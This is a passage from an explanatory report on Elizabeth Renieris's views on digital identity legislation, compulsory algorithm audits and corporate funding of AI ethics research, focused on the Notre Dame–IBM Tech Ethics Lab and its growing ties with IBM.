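At the hearing, she commented on the Improving Digital Identity Act, sponsored by the task force's chairman, Bill Foster. The bill would have created a federal task force on secure ways for government agencies to confirm people's identities. It would also have had the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) write a framework of standards. In her written statement, she called the bill a good first step. Under questioning, she raised what she called a "red flag" about its reliance on consumer consent, according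 to the transcript, *I Am Who I Say I Am* (U.S. House Committee on Financial Services, 2021). Another witness, David Kelts, whose company was piloting Utah's mobile driver's license, had just presented the holder's full consent as one of the license's strengths. Renieris has the better argument where refusing means losing access to a bank or a public benefit, because consent then offers little protection.

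Representative Sean Casten asked whether companies that hold personal data should owe fiduciary duties to the people it concerns. Renieris said duties of confidentiality and loyalty could make sense as a small part of a broader framework. Six months later, the lab funded the project to draft model laws on data loyalty.

### What became of the bill

The Improving Digital Identity Act never became law under that name. Two Democrats and two Republicans introduced it on June 30, 2021, as U.S. Congress' *H.R. 4258* (2021). The House Oversight and Reform Committee approved an amended version by 22 votes to 15 in July 2022, but the bill died without passing the House, according to LegiScan's *Improving Digital Identity Act of 2021* (2021). LegiScan's *Improving Digital Identity Act of 2022* (2022) shows that a Senate companion reached the calendar that December and also died. Senators Kyrsten Sinema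 and Cynthia Lummis tried again with the U.S. Congress' *Improving Digital Identity Act of 2023* (2023).

By February 2026, Congress had adopted part of the idea by directing NIST to develop voluntary guidelines for digital identity, according to a statement from Foster's office in MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Propose Federal Grants to Boost Secure Digital IDs* (2026). Foster and Republican Pete Sessions had just introduced a different bill, which would give states grants to build secure digital IDs. States that took the money could not abolish physical driver's licenses or force anyone to use a digital ID. Those rules would protect people who prefer a plastic card, but Renieris had also wanted limits on how often anyone could demand identification.

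## Renieris's views on companies and universities working together on ethics

Renieris thought companies and universities needed each other's help with technology ethics, but she did not expect their cooperation to replace law. She gave most of her reasons in a 2021 interview with MIT Sloan Management Review, a few months after she became director of the lab. In her view, universities have the scholarship and practitioners face the problems, so someone has to translate between them. She also thought companies need outside pressure, because even well-meaning ones answer to shareholders. IBM paid for the lab and helped run it, so the lab was only partly outside the industry it was meant to influence.

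### Translation and incentives

Renieris believed companies needed more than a translation of academic research, because a hard decision about a product soon becomes a decision about values. The people it affects want different things, and the company has to decide what kind of company it wants to be. She thought history and anthropology could help, since people in those fields have studied how earlier trade-offs turned out.

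Renieris thought incentives were a bigger obstacle than ignorance, and harder to fix. So much research and teaching material was available by 2021 that failing to consider the ethics of one's work seemed "more than negligent" to her, and almost reckless. But employees, executives, board members and shareholders have different incentives. Some companies want to do the right thing, she said, but are "beholden to quarterly reports and shareholders and resolutions" and need outside support to do what is probably in their own long-term interest.

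This is a fairly generous view of companies, since it suggests that ethics and profit mostly agree in the long run. But sometimes they conflict, and if a harmful product stays profitable for decades, encouragement won't be enough and someone has to stop the company from selling it. Renieris also wanted laws. "Education is not a substitute for regulation," she said, and she did not want to make consumers responsible for preventing harm.

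But Renieris also thought companies should start working on ethics before the law required it. Her model was dietary guidelines, which experts issued based on what they knew at the time and later revised.

### Why she wanted the law to require audits

When host Sam Ransbotham asked how to improve companies' incentives, Renieris said, as an example, that a company has no incentive to audit its algorithms and publish the result.

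Her answer combines two decisions, auditing a product and publishing the result, that carry different incentives. A company may well want a private audit, and Renieris acknowledged that an independent one could help it manage risk. The company has much less reason to publish the result. If the audit finds that a hiring tool rejects too many qualified women, publishing that finding gives evidence to regulators and potential plaintiffs. A competitor that never checked its own tool has nothing to disclose and may look better.

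A legal requirement removes most of that disadvantage because the competitor has to publish too. Renieris expected most companies to comply. She called such rules "process-oriented", meaning that they require a company to carry out a procedure but don't necessarily fix the result. She also suggested looking at the expertise of company boards and at share structures that let one or two founders control a company. She said other industries already accepted rules of this kind and technology companies should not be an exception.

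The argument for compulsory publication is strong, but Renieris did not say who should choose and pay the auditor. If the company does, it can choose a lenient one, and any auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. A law would also need to define what counts as an adequate audit.

A voluntary lab can help with that definition. It can test methods before a legislature makes them compulsory, draft model laws, and train people to do the work. The Notre Dame–IBM lab did some of this in its second call, when it funded BABL AI to write criteria for the bias audits that New York City already required. A lab can also give employees who want to change their company something to show their managers. But it can't make an unwilling company publish a bad result. Renieris's account of incentives implies that a lab's work would matter most when lawmakers, investors or customers used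 it to put pressure on companies.

### IBM's part in running the lab

IBM provided the lab's seed funding, which Renieris called "generous" in the interview, and by January 2022 IBM's Betsy Greytok was also the lab's co-director. When Renieris was appointed, she thanked IBM for its partnership and said she looked forward to working with "IBM and others," according to the University of Notre Dame's *Elizabeth M. Renieris appointed founding director*.

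The evidence for a joint steering committee dates from after Renieris left. Nuno Moniz took charge of the lab more than a year after her departure. The lab's *People*, a staff page from his tenure, lists three committee members from each side and names the university and IBM as co-chairs. IBM's members were its controller, the chief operating officer of IBM Research, and its chief privacy and trust officer, Christina Montgomery, whom Greytok had replaced by 2025–26. The committee may be older than these pages, but they don't show that it existed under Renieris.

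If the members vote equally, neither IBM nor Notre Dame can approve a project alone, but either can block one. The staff page doesn't explain what the committee decides, so it is unclear whether IBM's members help choose research themes or mainly oversee the budget. Nobody on the committee represents grantees, civil society or the public.

### How company money can influence research

In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2020) compared technology companies with the tobacco industry to argue that a funder can influence research without dictating its results. In 1954, when the public was learning about the link between smoking and lung cancer, tobacco companies promised to cooperate with health experts and created a research body that became the Council for Tobacco Research. By 1986, the Council claimed to have provided more than $130 million for research that led to nearly 2,600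 papers.

Much of the science was good, but most of it had nothing to do with tobacco's effects on health. Lawyers usually controlled the funding, and they rejected proposals that acknowledged smoking was dangerous. In a 1990 trial, jurors were given a list of the universities and medical schools the council had supported. Respected scientists on the council's advisory board also gave it credibility, as Mohamed Abdalla explained in the Future of Life Institute's *Mohamed Abdalla on Big Tech, Ethics-washing, and the Threat on Academic Integrity* (2020).

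The podcast's title uses the common term "ethics washing," which means using visible support for ethics to gain legitimacy or avoid regulation without changing conduct. Abdalla said that a company that invites outside institutions into a joint body but gives them no power gets only the appearance of responsibility.

Abdalla and Abdalla included IBM in their list of 14 "Big Tech" companies. They argued that companies can influence research without planning to, because researchers need grants and will adjust their proposals to suit a likely funder. They did not claim that these companies were deliberately manipulating research, though they noted that the tobacco industry's motives came to light only through litigation. They also accepted that the comparison with tobacco was imperfect, because technology's harms are harder to trace and most people think it has done more good than harm.

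Their figures are weaker than their argument. They looked at computer science professors at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley. Of the 33 who had published on AI ethics and whose funding they could determine, 19 (58%) had received Big Tech money at some point. But the proportion was the same among all AI professors with known funding (48 of 83). The figures therefore show that company money was common throughout the field, but not that companies were targeting ethicists. The comparison also did not test whether the money changed anyone's conclusions.

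The best evidence that company funding biases results comes from medicine, where studies sponsored by drug and device companies are more likely to favor the sponsor's product. Young, Katell and Krafft, in *Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference*, applied this lesson to a leading conference on fairness in computing. They focused on the work that ties to industry keep people from doing or publishing. Looking for such missing work is probably more useful in ethics research than looking for biased results, because ethics research seldom ends in a simple verdict on a product.

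Some critics also worry about even honest, useful research, because if companies mostly pay for ways to repair their systems, researchers may spend less time asking whether a system should exist or who gains power from it. Amana Raquib had told Renieris on her podcast that designers should first ask whether a system should exist.

Universities still had few defenses against these problems in 2025. USC's *Who's Shaping Tomorrow's AI Ethics?* (2025) found that Berkeley's computing division required researchers to disclose conflicts of interest, and that Stanford's AI institute said its research was independent of its funders. There was no standard way to check whether company money was changing the direction of research. *How Can We Know if You are Serious?* (Biddle, Nelson and Olugbade, 2025) discussed the related problem of companies' symbolic ethics offices. Good research can also have no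 effect. Daily Nous' *When There's no Fun in Funding* describes an ethicist who joins a project with a large technology firm after being told that the team will implement his recommendations, but his colleagues dismiss or ignore them.

### The case for accepting it, and the lab's early record

The simplest argument for working with a company is access. The Notre Dame Technology Ethics Center's *Notre Dame-IBM Tech Ethics Lab* cited IBM's expertise in AI and its strong connections in industry. Abdalla and Abdalla agreed that researchers can hardly do critical work on systems protected as trade secrets unless companies give them access. They preferred to solve this with a law forcing companies to admit independent researchers, which is close to Renieris's argument for compulsory audits. Until such a law exists, a university that refuses all cooperation may know less about the systems it criticizes.

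People may also dismiss good work because of who paid for it. Bietti (2020) warned in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing* that justified criticism of companies had led some people to trivialize ethics and moral philosophy altogether.

The lab's first grants are fairly good evidence against direct control by IBM. Anyone could apply, and none of the 26 winning teams listed an IBM affiliation. The lab funded a project that let communities set the agenda on biometric surveillance, and it almost certainly funded the model data loyalty law, while the tobacco lawyers would probably not have approved equivalent projects.

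These projects did not threaten IBM much, though. It sells mainly to other businesses, while the loyalty law would protect people who deal with a company directly. Rules on manipulative design and consumer data would also cost an advertising or social media company more than they would cost IBM. The list of grants can't show whether IBM's funding discouraged anyone from proposing a study of IBM, because a study that nobody proposed would not appear on it.

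The early work did not depend much on access to IBM either. IBM's money paid for BABL AI's and the legal scholars' time, but neither team needed to see inside the company's systems.

The concern about legitimacy has better support. In September 2021, while Renieris was director, a World Economic Forum article cited the lab as one of IBM's university partnerships, according to UMBC's *3 lessons from IBM on designing responsible, ethical AI* (2021). Three days later, the lab recommended a case study that the Forum had produced with an ethics center on IBM's approach to AI ethics. IBM then included the lab's 26 grants in its corporate responsibility report.

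The grants were real, and IBM was entitled to mention work it had paid for. But it gained a reputation for responsibility without having to show that the lab had changed IBM's own conduct. The lab's purpose made such a change less likely, since its founders hoped to "help other organizations address ethical issues," according to the lab's *About Us* page.

### What Renieris has said about corporate influence

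No public statement was found in which Renieris discusses IBM's funding as a conflict of interest. The interviewers did not ask her about it in 2021. The Berkman Klein Center's *Elizabeth Renieris* lists her articles and interviews up to April 2022. Several deal with privacy claims by Google and Facebook, but none of the titles mentions IBM or company funding of research.

She did help report other people's doubts about corporate ethics. In May 2022, Renieris, Kiron and their colleagues asked 21 experts whether companies should link responsible AI to corporate social responsibility. Eleven said yes. Simon Chesterman of the National University of Singapore pointed to an old worry that social responsibility programs put accountability in the marketing department, when it belongs with legal or compliance staff. Tae Wan Kim of Carnegie Mellon noted that companies can use ethics to manage their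 reputations, citing Enron, which supported charities while deceiving people. Renieris and her co-authors advised companies to reconsider the link if their social responsibility work was weak. They wrote the article with Boston Consulting Group, so she was evidently willing to work with companies on such questions.

Her strongest criticism concerns privacy. Renieris (2023) titled one chapter of *Beyond Data* "(Data) Privacy, the Handmaiden." In her own summary of the book, she argued that current law lets companies "refashion the right to privacy in their own image," reducing it to data security, which she had told Congress was inadequate. They can even use privacy as a reason to shut out competitors. Su, in *New Technologies and the Return to Human Rights*, thought the book clearly showed the limits of data protection law but gave few details of how human rights would work as a replacement.

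Renieris's argument is very close to the concern about research funding. Abdalla and Abdalla complained that a workshop organized by Google researchers dealt mostly with confidentiality and much less with privacy as a human right. In both cases, a company promotes the version of a value that its engineers can satisfy. Renieris was writing about law and products, but her argument could easily apply to a company that helps define "responsible AI" through a university.

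She was more suspicious of large companies in a 2023 interview, Information Age's *Elizabeth Renieris*. She said their calls for a new global AI regulator were a way to delay, because existing laws could cover perhaps 90% or more of AI uses. She wanted governments to give current regulators more resources and to enforce competition law first. She also said that large companies let research groups and start-ups develop technology out of regulators' sight and then absorb it. She made that comment about products and did not mention ethics labs.

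Renieris's 2023 position is a little hard to reconcile with her earlier call for compulsory audits, since many places would need a new law to require them. But she said existing law should come first, which leaves room for new rules later. In both interviews, she thought companies would follow their incentives unless someone changed those incentives.

### Closer ties with IBM after 2022

The lab later worked much more closely with IBM. In May 2024 it announced almost $300,000 in funding for ten projects on large language models, which paired 10 Notre Dame faculty members with 15 IBM researchers, according to the Lucy Family Institute for Data & Society's *Notre Dame Faculty and IBM Research Partner to Advance Research in Ethics*. The lab later added an eleventh project, on AI agents. The teams expected to finish in 2024 but took until December 2025.

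This was still less than a third of what the Notre Dame–IBM Technology Ethics Lab had awarded outside teams in its third call a month earlier. But the next round for outside teams, in January 2025, was worth $345,000. The program shrank further in 2026, although winners of that year's small first grants could each apply for up to $100,000 to continue.

The paired projects had access that the first grantees had lacked, but they were less independent. IBM employees helped do the research, and Moniz, who directed the lab, worked on four of the eleven projects. The Notre Dame-IBM Technology Ethics Lab credits the program with 21 papers and five open tools, benchmarks or datasets. One team created "Benchmark Cards," a standard way to document what a test of a language model measures. Another examined how efforts to reach consensus on training data can silence people who disagree. None of the project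 summaries describes an assessment of IBM's own products or conduct.

One project, on the "return on investment" of AI ethics, bears directly on Renieris's argument. Three IBM researchers and two outside collaborators built a framework and a tool for measuring what a company gains from spending money on ethics. Managers could cite large gains to shareholders who object to the cost, while small gains would strengthen the case for regulation, because companies won't make the effort voluntarily. A tool that only helps managers find gains would fail to identify the cases where a law is most needed.

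IBM also became part of the lab's training and events. In 2025 the lab began placing Notre Dame graduate students at IBM for 12 weeks in the summer. The first, Perla Khattar, studied the risks of artificially generated "synthetic" data, which companies often treat as a safe substitute for real data. Renieris had warned in her summary of *Beyond Data* that companies could use synthetic data to get around privacy law. Khattar's work contributed to a white paper sponsored by IBM's Responsible Technology Board.

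The lab has also supported outside scrutiny of AI by journalists, who can investigate any company, including IBM. With the MacArthur and Ford foundations, it backed a Pulitzer Center program that trained nearly 3,000 journalists to report on AI, almost three times the original target.

By 2025–26 the lab had two directors, Megan McDermott for Notre Dame and Sara Berger for IBM. According to Walton's *Megan McDermott joins ND–IBM Tech Ethics Lab as new Notre Dame director*, McDermott led the lab's planning and operations and Berger led IBM's side of the work. In October 2025 they brought nearly 200 senior people from business, technology and universities to a conference at IBM's New York offices. One of its main themes was that "ethics must earn their keep," and the directors wrote afterward that ethical and effective AI are "inseparable." Renieris had been less sure in 2021, when she asked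 what trade-offs lay behind claims of better outcomes from AI.
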